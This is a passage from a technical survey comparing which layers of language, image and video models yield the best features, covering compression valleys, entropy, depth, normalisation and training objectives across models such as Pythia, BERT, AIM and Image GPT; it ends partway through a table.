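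This difference is unsurprising given how the two readouts collect information. A classification token enters the model as the same vector for every text, so it can only receive information about the text through attention, layer by layer. The mean of the token vectors already reflects the text's words at the input, which is often enough to tell a sports story from a business story, or a lost card from a failed transfer. Later layers mix each word with its context, which can make the word's identity harder for a linear classifier to extract.

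The late peak also occurs with the weaker readout. Batra and colleagues compared readouts on the same model, classification dataset and probe, using the best layer for each. The mean beat the classification token in 96.3% of cases, by 8.3 points on average, and the last token in all 36 comparisons, by 29.4 points. For sentence similarity, they compared only the classification token and the last token, and the classification token did better in 76.5% of cases.

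A prompt can also change the readout. *ReverseEOL* found the second-to-last layer best or nearly best when using prompting methods such as PromptEOL, which prompts the model to express a sentence's meaning in one word and takes the vector from which the model would predict that word. The prompt turns next-token prediction into a kind of summary. Since the late layers work on next-token prediction, it makes sense that the best layer for this readout is near the top, even in an autoregressive model.

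The best layer also depends on how the features are used. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used text features from Mistral-7B, a decoder, to guide an image generator. Layer 15 worked better than the input, the last layer and the second-to-last layer. However, the last layer of T5, an encoder-decoder, worked better than any single Mistral layer. On Batra and colleagues' classification tasks, the last layers of T5-type models did worst of all relative to their best layers. This may be because T5's decoder learns to use the encoder's last-layer vectors token by token. An image generator can use the vectors in a similar way, but a classifier that receives only their average cannot.

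### Results by training objective

Among the encoders that Batra and colleagues tested, most of them trained on masked text, the median best layer was 73% of the way up, and half of the best layers fell between 48% and 92%. The best layer beat the last by 3.00 points on average, but the last layer was still the single best in 23.5% of the encoder evaluations, compared with about 8% for a layer picked at random in a 12-layer model.

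For the contrastive sentence models, which were trained to produce useful text vectors, the median best layer was 92% of the way up. The distance-from-training explanation predicts this, because the last layer of such a model was trained on a task very similar to the test.

How early a layer gives near-best features depends on the test, even among models trained with the same objective. For models trained with ordinary masked language modelling, a layer in the first third came within one point of the best in 60.4% of classification runs and 42.0% of pair-classification runs, but in only 3.1% of sentence-similarity runs. Recognising a text's topic may require little more than its words, while judging how close two sentences are in meaning depends more on how the words combine.

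Comparing objectives fairly therefore requires the same kind of task and the same readout. The largest set of comparable results is for classification with the mean of the token vectors:

| Training | Models | Runs | Median depth of best layer | Best layer minus last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked training | 7 | 56 | 32% | 3.6 |
| Detecting replaced tokens | 1 | 8 | 33% | 8.1 |
| Restoring hidden stretches of text (T5 type) | 3 | 18 | 8% | 29.5 |
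| Contrastive training added to T5-type models | 2 | 12 | 8% | 9.3 |

The gap of 29.5 points in the third row is far larger than the highest average gain that Skean and colleagues report. But T5-type training is masked on the input side and autoregressive on the output side, so the result doesn't clearly support or count against autoregression. The encoder reads a text with stretches hidden, using attention in both directions, and the decoder writes the missing stretches one token at a time. Because the peak is so close to the input, the gap also reflects the last layer's poor text features more than any special quality of the middle layers.

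The last row bears on a broader claim in the survey by Batra and colleagues, that contrastive sentence encoders peak early under the mean readout. The result they tabulate comes from 12 runs on two models built from T5. T5-type models peak just as early without the contrastive stage, so the early peak may come from T5. In another 24 classification runs, which cover all readouts and use contrastive models built on BERT-style encoders, an early layer came within a point of the best only 7 times.

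The table has no row for autoregressive models because Batra and colleagues tested their four decoders (GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B) only on multiple-choice questions. They argue that left-to-right attention cannot treat the two texts of a pair symmetrically, but this does not explain why they left out single-text classification. They also gave the masked encoders no multiple-choice questions, so the two groups that matter most to the autoregressive claim share no task in the survey.

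The decoders and encoder-decoders shared a task. On that task, the best decoder layer beat the last by an average of 1.6 points across all runs. Half of the decoder runs used a readout labelled as the classification token, which these decoders do not have. If the readout came from the first position instead, the causal mask would keep it from containing any information about the question, and the curve across layers would have to be flat. The curves for those runs were nearly flat, with a gap of 0.5 points. The averages imply a gap of about 2.7 points for the runs that used the last token, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 points for the encoder-decoders on the same questions.

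This is weak evidence that autoregressive models have the larger advantage. A probe that does little better than guessing at every layer will also show almost no gap, and the science and commonsense questions are hard for models this small.

### Whether the compressed layers are the useful ones

Skean and colleagues connect the two effects by arguing that Pythia's middle layers work well because they balance context and compression. As evidence, they correlated each measure with the average task score across the layers of Pythia-410M. They used distance correlation, which is zero when two quantities are independent and near one when they depend strongly on each other in any way. It was 0.81 for prompt entropy and between 0.76 and 0.86 for all six measures. Distance correlation has no sign, but the rank correlation for prompt entropy was negative, so the more compressed layers scored higher.

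In BERT the order of the measures was almost reversed, with dataset entropy most strongly associated with the scores and prompt entropy least. Compression within a text may therefore be linked to useful features only in some models. In presentation slides, Skean labels the correlation as one found in autoregressive transformers.

In a conference talk on the paper, Skean and colleagues drew on the correlation to recommend a rule for autoregressive transformers: measure prompt entropy and use the layer where it is lowest. They claim a gain of 5–10% without further training. The paper contains no test of this rule. In the paper, they chose layers by dataset entropy or by InfoNCE or DiME, which both measure resistance to typing errors. Choosing by DiME raised Pythia-410M's average MTEB score by 3%.

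That selection method also contradicts Skean and colleagues' own theory. DiME is high when two corrupted copies of one passage have much more similar vectors than copies of different passages, which is a sign of good features under the theory. But they picked the layer with the *lowest* DiME, because low DiME correlated with high scores in Pythia. The correlation may be useful for choosing a layer in that model, but the theory does not explain it.

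In the 2024 study, Skean and colleagues also compared entropy with accuracy on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In Llama3-8B, they found a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of intermediate layers and accuracy. They found none in Mamba2-8B, and suggest that Llama compresses information more effectively. However, Mamba2 answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so there was hardly any performance for entropy to correlate with. MMLU also scores the whole model's answers, so even Llama's correlation does not show that the compressed layers hold the best features.

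An average over prompts can also hide differences between them. In some middle layers of the transformers, the same study found two separate groups of prompts, one with high entropy and one with low. The split was clearest for conversations with a medical chatbot and did not occur in the state-space models. Prompt length, complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain it. When prompts split this way, the layer with the lowest average entropy could depend on the mix of prompts.

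*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses the opposite rule, favouring layers with high entropy. It chooses layers for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts tokens that a larger one then checks. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy was high at the first layer, dropped sharply and peaked again around layer 27, so the method also requires the layer to be past the middle. In Qwen3-4B, the later peak was at layer 28. Drafting is close to next-token prediction, so a preference for late layers is plausible there, but it need not hold for classification or sentence similarity.

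The survey by Batra and colleagues seems to contradict the low-entropy rule more directly, since high effective rank was the best single predictor of a good layer. The layer with the highest effective rank was among the top three in 42.8% of evaluations, compared with 38.9% for the last layer. They then combined effective rank with measures of the spectrum's shape and stability and a mild preference for layers about four-fifths of the way up. The combined score gained 1.20 of the available 3.00 points, compared with 0.45 for effective rank alone. The gain disappeared when they removed the effective-rank term.

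Batra and colleagues reduced each text to one vector before computing effective rank, so their effective rank measures how widely the texts' vectors spread out and can be high where prompt entropy is low.

Suppose each of a text's 100 token vectors is the sum of a shared part of length 1, along a direction specific to that text, and an individual part of length $s$. If the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, the text's Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of $100 + s^2$ and 99 eigenvalues of $s^2$.

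When $s$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the shared direction's share of the total rises from 50.5% to 99%, and prompt entropy falls from 2.97 to 0.10 nats. Averaging the tokens leaves the shared part intact and shrinks the individual part to $s/10$, so the text's vector is the shared part plus a remainder of length 0.1 when $s = 1$ and 0.01 when $s = 0.1$. The change in $s$ therefore removes almost all the prompt entropy but hardly alters the text vectors, and so hardly alters their effective rank.

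Low prompt entropy doesn't guarantee good features. If the shared direction in this example were the same for every text, prompt entropy would be just as low, but the average vectors would be almost identical, so it would be hard for a classifier to distinguish the texts.

A high effective rank does not guarantee good features either. In the encoders, the best layer for classification had a slightly higher effective rank than the last layer, by 0.15 on a normalised scale from 0 to 2, though the median difference was zero. The best layer had a lower effective rank than the last layer by 0.22 for pair classification and by 0.72 for sentence similarity. The direction of the difference depended on the task, even though effective rank was computed in the same way on the same group of models.

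Some conflicts remain after accounting for the difference between tokens and texts. In Pythia, Skean and colleagues found that low *dataset* entropy also went with high scores, and this measure uses one vector per text, as effective rank does in the survey. The two groups tested different models, and most MTEB tasks compare raw vectors, while the survey relied on trained probes. The formula may also matter, because on the same encoders, with one vector per text, choosing a layer by effective rank beat using the last layer, but choosing one by entropy did not.

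## Effects of depth, size and training time within one model family

Decoders may have compression valleys because they are deep rather than because they predict the next token. Comparisons within one model family can test this because they hold the objective, the causal mask and the training text constant.

### The Pythia size series

Skean and colleagues measured Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and report that the dip in prompt entropy deepens with size. The larger models also had smoother token paths and were less affected by typing errors. However, the paper gives no numbers for the depth of the dip, and the caption of the plot it cites describes a comparison of Pythia, Mamba and BERT, not of Pythia sizes. It also gives no task scores for the series, so it doesn't show whether the mid-layer advantage changes with size.

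The series cannot isolate depth, because Pythia's designers changed the number of layers and the width (the length of each token vector) together:

| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 | 128 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 |

The first two models have the same number of layers but different widths, and the largest model, Pythia-1B, has fewer layers than Pythia-410M. If the dip is deeper in Pythia-1B than in Pythia-410M, the number of layers cannot be the reason. Width, parameter count and accuracy at predicting text all rise through the series, and any of them could produce the trend.

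Width also affects entropy directly. A hundred random vectors have an entropy of about 4.2 nats in 128 dimensions and 4.6 nats in 2,048, because they overlap less in higher dimensions. Entropy therefore has slightly further to fall in a wide model, which makes the dip look a little deeper.

Pythia-1.4B would allow a better test. It has the same width as Pythia-1B but 24 layers instead of 16, and the same number of layers as Pythia-410M but twice the width. Comparing entropy curves for these three models would show the effects of depth and width almost separately, without any new training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plotted entropy across the Pythia family, but they used a single maths problem and aimed only to show that the drop recurs.

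The peak in intrinsic dimension, another mid-layer pattern, also grows with model size. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports peaks of about 25, 28 and 32 in the small, medium and large versions of iGPT, an autoregressive image model. The peak grew with size in protein models too, including the ESM-2 family, which was trained with masking. A stronger pattern in larger models is therefore not in itself a sign of autoregressive training.

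### Experiments on the number of layers

Several groups have varied the number of layers while holding the parameter count roughly fixed, to see which depth predicts text best. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a clearer benefit from depth, with a 36-layer model consistently beating a wider 9-layer model of the same size. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 architectures and found that too many layers increase the loss. Their 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 nats higher than that of their 32-layer model, although the 64-layer model also had 7% fewer parameters.

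The deeper models in these comparisons are also narrower, so the comparisons would not isolate the effect of depth even if the researchers had recorded entropy. A better design keeps the width fixed and shrinks the feed-forward blocks as layers are added. *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) includes one such pair, in which 12 layers with 4,096 feed-forward units each did better than 6 layers with 8,192.

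*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) turns this design into a rule for decoders. If $d$ is the width of both the stream and the attention block, and $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ is the number of feed-forward units, one layer has about

$$2\,d\,d_{\mathrm{ff}} + 4\,d^2$$

parameters. With the common choice $d_{\mathrm{ff}} = 4d$, that is $12d^2$. Doubling the number of layers leaves $6d^2$ for each, so $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ has to shrink to $d$. The attention blocks and the token vectors keep their size, and entropy curves from the two models would be directly comparable.

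None of these five studies measured entropy or probe accuracy layer by layer. They measured prediction error or, in the compositional study, how well models handle new combinations of familiar parts. It is therefore still unknown whether a 36-layer model has a deeper valley than a 9-layer model of the same size. Even the fixed-width design may not isolate the effect of depth, because it shrinks the feed-forward blocks. Massive activations come mainly from those blocks, so shrinking them could itself change the valley.

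### Comparing layers by percentage

Massive activations do not scale in proportion to the number of layers, so they don't fit the assumption behind plotting layers by percentage depth, as Skean and colleagues do, which is that every stage of processing scales that way.

Sun and colleagues located the blocks where massive activations begin and end, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The activations begin at blocks 8 and 10 of 56 in Qwen2.5-7B, and at block 10 of 96 in Qwen2.5-14B. In both models they end within the last seven blocks, so the larger model's extra layers mostly lengthen the span between where they begin and end.

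As a percentage of depth, block 10 is at 18% in the smaller model and 10% in the larger. If entropy drops where the massive activations begin, the larger model will seem to compress earlier, even though the drop comes after the same number of blocks in both. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define three phases of processing by percentage of depth. The first phase covers the first 20%, but they note that it lasts only one layer in some models.

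Intrinsic dimension is better plotted against percentage depth than against layer number. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which studies models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, found that the intrinsic-dimension curves of two model sizes lined up closely when plotted this way. A fair comparison of several measures therefore needs both layer number and percentage depth.

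Depth percentages are also coarse in short models. In Pythia-410M, entropy drops at layer 5, about 21% of the way through the model, but layer 5 of a six-layer model is at 83%. The meaning of "layer" also varies by architecture. Mamba-370M has 48 layers and Pythia-410M has 24, partly because a Mamba layer is a single block and a transformer layer is two.

### Checkpoints from the start of training

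Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, all have the same depth and width. Skean and colleagues measured Pythia-410M from step 1 to the final step, 143,000. Prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, which changed most, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase.

LiDAR, which Skean and colleagues use to score how well corrupted copies of a passage stay together, also fell in the middle layers as training went on. But it was higher in larger models, which they interpret as better filtering of noise. The dip was deeper with both more training and more parameters, while LiDAR changed in opposite directions, so better filtering cannot explain the dip in both cases.

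Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed Pythia-410M, 6.9B and 12B through training. They report that the entropy drop, the attention sinks and the large first-token norm appear together around step 1,000 and remain linked from then on. This timing is based on one maths word problem and a sparse set of checkpoints, with none between step 1 and step 1,000. The data place the onset within the first 0.7% of training but don't show which of the three came first. Pythia's developers released nine checkpoints from that gap, so the order could be measured.

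The steady fall in one study and the early onset in the other are compatible if the valley appears early and then deepens. Skean and colleagues (2024) report a result that is harder to reconcile. They gave Pythia 512 random tokens at a time and found that entropy was flat across layers at the start of training, but compression then grew towards the *final* layers instead of the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the layer where the drop begins does not depend on the input, but they tested only meaningful input (maths, code and web text). Compression may be strongest at different layers for meaningful and random text.

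At step 1, Pythia-410M already has 24 layers, a causal mask, residual connections and pre-norm, but almost no mid-depth valley. These features are therefore not enough to produce the valley without training, even together. Depth could still be necessary, or could help training produce a deeper valley.

The Pythia checkpoints can't show that next-token prediction causes the valley either, because Pythia was trained only on that objective. A masked model might also start flat and develop a valley, much as EuroBERT's feed-forward activations collapsed during masked training.

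### Depth in untrained networks

Work on simpler networks helps explain why an untrained transformer doesn't collapse. *Transforming Rank* analyses stacks of residual blocks with random weights and no attention, and finds that the loss of rank depends on the block's design. In the worst case, each block has one weight matrix followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs are then positive on average in every coordinate, so all blocks add a partly shared vector to the stream. The shared part grows in proportion to depth, while the random parts partly cancel and grow only with the square root of depth. After 512 blocks, a single direction carried practically all of the squared length.

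A transformer's feed-forward block has a second matrix, which turns each block's average output in a different random direction. With this matrix added, the effective rank remained a sizeable fraction of the width. The strongest direction still carried 70% of the total after 512 blocks, so extreme depth can concentrate vectors along one direction without training. However, there was no recovery in the later layers, so this concentration does not form a valley.

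The placement of normalisation also affects how much each block changes the residual stream. Under pre-norm, each untrained block adds an output of roughly constant size to a stream whose magnitude grows with the square root of depth, so the hundredth block has about a tenth of the first block's relative effect. Under post-norm, which BERT uses, the stream is rescaled to a fixed magnitude after every addition, so a block's relative effect does not shrink with depth.

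*Transforming Rank* finds that post-norm networks lose far more rank with depth than pre-norm networks, where rank is the number of independent changes to the input that still affect the output. If this loss caused the mid-depth compression, BERT, which is post-norm, should compress more than Pythia, which is pre-norm, but BERT has the higher entropy. This argument is only suggestive, because this rank does not measure how widely the tokens of a text spread, and BERT-base has only 12 layers.

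Depth alone does not seem to produce richer features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) broke hidden vectors into simpler learned features and recorded which tokens activated each one most. In the trained model, fewer features responded mainly to a single token in later layers. In models with randomised weights, features responded to one or a few tokens and did not become more complex with depth. The study did not use linear probes, but its results give no reason to expect a mid-layer advantage before training.

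### Normalisation and the late layers

Late layers in pre-norm models still change the residual stream little after training. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation was placed. Under pre-norm, the angle between the representations of neighbouring layers shrank with depth, and removing a single layer after the first usually barely hurt performance. Under post-norm, the early layers resembled each other most and the later ones became increasingly distinct. Both models were autoregressive, so the objective alone does not determine how much the late layers change the stream.

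*IMU-1* (2026) calls the pre-norm pattern the "curse of depth". Following earlier work, it divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$ so that deeper layers can contribute more to the output.

Weak late layers could help explain why the valley is so long. A layer that adds little to the residual stream leaves the stream's entropy almost unchanged, so compression from an early block persists until a later block makes a large change. Sun and colleagues found such changes near the end of the network, where one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations.

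The late layers' weak effect also makes the mid-layer advantage harder to explain. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that MTEB scores in decoders peak between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, with early and late layers 10–20% worse. If the late layers did almost nothing, scores would level off after the peak instead of falling. The late layers must therefore change the residual stream in ways that matter for these tasks, either through many small steps or through a few large ones near the output.

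Post-norm can also stop massive activations from persisting in an autoregressive model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced pre-norm with post-norm and still found attention sinks in 13.5% of heads, but the massive values appeared only just before each normalisation, not in the vectors passed to the next layer. If the valley depends on a very long first-token vector in the residual stream, this model should have no valley, even though it was trained on next-token prediction. Neither this experiment nor the *Mix-LN* comparison reports matrix-based entropy, which would test that prediction with the training objective held fixed.

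## Autoregressive image and video models

Image models can help separate the effects of autoregressive training from those of text. Most are trained with other objectives, and the parts of a photograph, unlike the words in a sentence, have no natural order. If the compression valley and the mid-layer advantage also appear in image models trained to predict the next part of an image, the cause cannot be specific to language.

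### Turning an image into a sequence

Next-pixel and next-patch prediction both require an order, usually raster order, which runs row by row from the top left. The model predicts each pixel or patch from the ones before it, as a language model predicts tokens.

In Image GPT, a family of models OpenAI released in 2020, each token is a pixel. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, too many for a transformer of that time, so OpenAI shrank the images and mapped each pixel to one of 512 colours. A 32 × 32 image becomes a sequence of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and the model can be trained on it with the same loss as a language model.

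AIM, a family of models from Apple, predicts patches instead. El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, cut each 224 × 224 image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A patch contains 588 colour values, so no vocabulary could list every possible patch. AIM outputs the values directly, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted patch $\hat{x}_k$ and the true patch $x_k$, averaged over the image's $K$ patches:

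$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\hat{x}_k - x_k\|^2$$

The best prediction under this loss is the average of all plausible next patches. The final output therefore tends to be a blurred image patch, which is very different from a label such as "cat".

The order in which a model predicts the parts of an image affects its features. El-Nouby and colleagues compared four orders on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 77.4% with raster order, 76.3% with a spiral, 76.0% with a checkerboard and 75.7% with a fixed random order. They suggest that raster order does best because prediction stays about equally hard throughout the sequence, while in the other orders it gets easier towards the end.

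### The peak in Image GPT

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), the paper that introduced Image GPT, Chen, Radford and colleagues first found that autoregressive image models have their best features in the middle layers. They froze the trained model, averaged the vectors over all pixel positions at each layer, and trained a linear classifier on each layer's averages. Accuracy rose up to about the middle layer and then fell. In a version with 1.4 billion parameters, a classifier trained on the best layer reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of small images.

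Chen and colleagues contrasted this curve with that of supervised networks, whose features usually keep improving up to the layer just below the output. They proposed that Image GPT works in two phases. In the first, each position gathers information from its context to build a representation of the whole image. In the second, the model uses that representation to predict the next pixel, which depends more on local colour than on what the image shows.

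This explanation is not specific to autoregression, because the last layers of a masked model may have to reproduce pixels too.

### Prefix attention and the prediction head in AIM

AIM differs from a GPT-style model in its attention mask. For each training image, El-Nouby and colleagues draw a random prefix length between 1 and 255 patches. Patches in the prefix attend to each other in both directions. The causal mask and the loss apply only to the remaining patches, about half of the image on average.

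A model trained with prefix attention still works when the causal mask is removed after training. El-Nouby and colleagues trained one version with an ordinary causal mask, and its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 52.3% when they removed the mask for testing. The version trained with prefix attention scored 76.9% with the mask and 78.2% without it.

AIM also has an unusually large prediction head. Its twelve feed-forward blocks sit on top of the transformer layers, or trunk, and separately turn each patch's vector into a predicted patch. El-Nouby and colleagues discard the head after training, but training without it lowers the trunk's last-layer accuracy from 78.2% to 75.4%. They suggest that the head handles pixel-level detail, so the trunk can learn features that transfer better.

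AIM has no classification token, so its readout is an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch before a linear classifier assigns the label. The best layer beat the last one in all four sizes:

| ImageNet accuracy | AIM-0.6B | AIM-1B | AIM-3B | AIM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.5% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Best layer | 79.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Gain in points | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

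With 50,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points, so these gains are too large to come from picking the luckiest of a few dozen layers. The gains may be slightly understated, because the last-layer scores match the main results, for which El-Nouby and colleagues averaged the features of the last six layers after finding that this helped a little.

Accuracy has a broad peak about two-thirds of the way up the trunk and does not fall steeply after it. In AIM-7B, the best features came from layer 20 of 32. The head adds twelve more blocks, so this layer is 45% of the way through the full network that El-Nouby and colleagues trained, and AIM's "last layer" is twelve blocks before the point where prediction ends.

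The advantage also depends on the test. El-Nouby and colleagues tried layer 20 of AIM-7B on 14 more recognition tests, and the average over all 15 was 79.6%, compared with 77.8% for the last layer. The gain was 8.1 points on infographics and 4.6 on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. But the last layer did better by 1.7 points on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, and marginally better on two other tests. Late layers may keep more of the fine texture that matters in microscope images, which would fit the distance-from-training explanation, but these results don't show whether they do.

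El-Nouby and colleagues attribute the peak to the generative objective, which differs from recognition tasks. They also ran a comparison that comes close to testing whether the objective must be autoregressive. Keeping the architecture and optimisation fixed, they trained AIM-0.6B on ImageNet with masking instead of next-patch prediction:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 78.2% |
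| Masked, 75% of patches hidden | 77.8% |
| Masked, 50% of patches hidden | 70.3% |

The masking rate mattered far more than the switch from the better masked version to the autoregressive one. But the comparison gives only one score per model, so it does not show whether the masked versions also had their best features before the last layer. Probing every layer of these three models would directly test whether autoregressive training explains the mid-layer advantage.

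### AIMv2 and Toto

AIM's successor, AIMv2, moves more of the prediction out of the layers that supply the features. It pairs a 24-layer image encoder, which uses prefix attention, with a separate 12-layer decoder (Fini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024, *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders*). The decoder has a causal mask and predicts the image's patches, then the words of its caption.

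At 0.6 billion parameters, AIMv2 reaches 87.5% on ImageNet from its last encoder layer, compared with 78.5% for AIM. Most of this improvement seems to come from the captions. In a smaller experiment, training on patches alone gave 72.0%, on captions alone 85.4% and on both 85.6%. Fini and colleagues trained their probes on the last layer, so these scores do not show whether an earlier layer would have done better. If late layers lose useful features because they have to make the prediction, AIMv2's separate decoder should have reduced or removed the mid-layer advantage.

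The mid-layer advantage also appears in video models. In *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, Rajasegaran and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Toto on more than a trillion visual tokens. A separate tokenizer turns each frame into discrete tokens, and a causal transformer based on Llama predicts the next token. At every model size, image classification, action recognition and object tracking all worked best with features from about halfway up the network. Middle layers also did well in a task where a robot picked up objects.

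| Model | What it predicts | Attention during training | Best layer for recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image GPT | Next pixel | Causal | About the middle |
| AIM | Next patch | Prefix | About two-thirds up the trunk |
| AIMv2 | Next patch, then caption | Prefix in the encoder, causal in the decoder | Scores for the last layer only |
| Toto | Next visual token | Causal | About the middle |

The mid-layer advantage therefore appears in three model families with different targets, training data and attention masks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of AIM's design. The probe results do not show whether Image GPT or Toto also has a compression valley.

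### Intrinsic dimension in Image GPT and protein models

A comparison with masked models suggests that some of the changes across depth are not specific to autoregression. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani and colleagues compared Image GPT with ESM-2, a family of protein models trained to restore hidden amino acids in a protein chain from the visible ones on both sides.

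They averaged the token vectors of each image or protein at every layer, then estimated the intrinsic dimension of these averages with TwoNN. They used 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes and about 25,000 proteins.

In both ESM-2 and Image GPT, intrinsic dimension rose to an early peak, of about 32 in the largest versions. In ESM-2 it then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again near the output. In Image GPT it fell only to about 22, around 40% of the way through the layers, and the two larger versions had a second, shallower peak near the end. In both families, intrinsic dimension was roughly the same at the output as at the input.

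Valeriani and colleagues also counted how many of each image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its ImageNet class, and how many of each protein's 10 nearest neighbours shared its superfamily, a group of related proteins whose sequences may differ widely. In both model families, neighbours matched most often in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak.

The two families also developed in a similar order during training, with the early peak forming first and the fall in dimension coming later. Image GPT's curve was flat before training.

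ESM-2, like BERT, was trained with masking rather than autoregressively, and its best features come before the last layer. It also had the larger fall in intrinsic dimension. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to reconstruction in general. They propose that the early layers expand the data, the middle layers compress it into a meaningful form, and the late layers decode it to recover the details of the input.

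The difference in the size of the fall does not show that masking compresses more, because proteins and photographs are very different data. The result also does not show that ESM-2 has a compression valley. Valeriani and colleagues took the vectors after the first normalisation in each block and averaged them over the sequence. Normalisation removes most of the influence of an unusually long token vector, so a valley that such a token causes in the residual stream might not appear in their curves.

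Cheng and colleagues found that classifiers on language models reached or approached their best accuracy inside the peak in intrinsic dimension, whereas Image GPT and ESM-2 had their most meaningful neighbourhoods after it. Researchers therefore cannot use the same rule about the dimension curve to find the best layer in every kind of model.

### Comparing AIM with four other vision models

Skean and colleagues extended their claim from text to images by comparing AIM on ImageNet with the supervised ViT, the masked models BEiT and MAE, and the joint-embedding model DINOv2. They probed every layer of each model and computed the same measures they had used for language models.

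In ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, accuracy increased through the last layers. Invariance, which measures how little an image's vector changes when the image is altered, also increased steadily. In AIM, an autoregressive image model, entropy dipped and accuracy peaked at the intermediate layers, as they did in Pythia on text. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes the pattern in both domains.

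All five vision models use pre-norm, so the placement of normalisation cannot explain why AIM differs from the others. In this respect, the comparison is better than the one between BERT and Pythia. The result also shows that pre-norm transformers do not always have their best features in the middle layers.

But AIM is the only autoregressive model in the comparison, and it differs from the other four in many ways besides its objective. Its prefix attention, its head of twelve feed-forward blocks and its training mixture of two billion web images with ImageNet could each have contributed to its results. Image GPT and Toto partly address this problem for the mid-layer advantage, since they share AIM's objective but lack its prefix attention. AIM is still the only example of the entropy valley among these image and video models.

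Training data could matter separately from the training objective. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful sets of layers were usually late in models trained on ImageNet alone but often earlier in CLIP, a contrastive model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They suggest that broader data spreads useful features across more layers. They did not test an autoregressive image model, but AIM's training data was also broad.

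AIM also fits the proposed mechanism poorly. Skean and colleagues attribute compression to strict patch-by-patch prediction, but AIM's prefix patches attend to each other in both directions during training, and El-Nouby and colleagues remove the mask entirely for recognition tests. The mid-layer advantage remains even when every patch can attend to the whole image, so it isn't caused by a lack of access to later patches at test time. Training under a partly causal mask may still have shaped the weights.

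The contrast in accuracy is smaller than the description suggests. El-Nouby and colleagues found that AIM's last layer is only 0.9 to 1.7 points less accurate than its best one. In a separate experiment on their smallest model, adding the prediction head raised last-layer accuracy by 2.8 points with the same objective. A gap this small between the best and last layers could therefore depend on the design of the head as well as on autoregression.

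The comparison also uses only one dataset, ImageNet, which several of the models were trained on. ViT's supervised training even taught it to sort photographs into labelled classes. Although accuracy rises with depth on ImageNet, the last layer may not be the best on other images.

The two masked models, BEiT and MAE, provide the most useful evidence on whether the cause is autoregression or reconstruction in general. The explanations by Chen, El-Nouby and Valeriani and their colleagues all imply that late layers should lose useful features when they have to reproduce the input. BEiT and MAE also reconstruct their input, but in the comparison by Skean and colleagues their features kept improving through the last layer. MAE's result is easier to reconcile with these explanations, because its pixels come from a separate decoder that users discard. BEiT has no such decoder, so its steady rise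 on ImageNet is stronger evidence that the objective has to be autoregressive for late layers to lose useful features.

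## Image models trained without autoregression, on familiar and new data

When Skean and colleagues probed ViT, BEiT, MAE and DINOv2 on ImageNet, they found the best features in the last layers, but all four models' training data included ImageNet photographs. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) pointed this out in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* and tested whether the last layer still has the best features under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data.

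### A supervised model on eleven datasets

They used a single model, a 12-layer, 86-million-parameter vision transformer trained to label the images in ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet. They trained a linear probe on the classification token's vector at each layer. The 11 test datasets were CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, five corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, two sets of clip art and sketches, and photographs of flowers and pets.

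The last layers remained strong on the flowers, but late layers did progressively worse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with altered contrast and CIFAR-10 with speckle noise. Odonnat and colleagues then finetuned the model on each dataset, training all its weights further on that dataset's images and labels. After finetuning, the last layer was the best again.

They show the accuracy of each layer only in plots, but they tabulate the accuracy of the best layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which covers the same comparison, gives the accuracies after finetuning:

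| Dataset | Frozen model, best layer | Finetuned model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.62% | 99.15% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07% | 99.02% | 7.0 |
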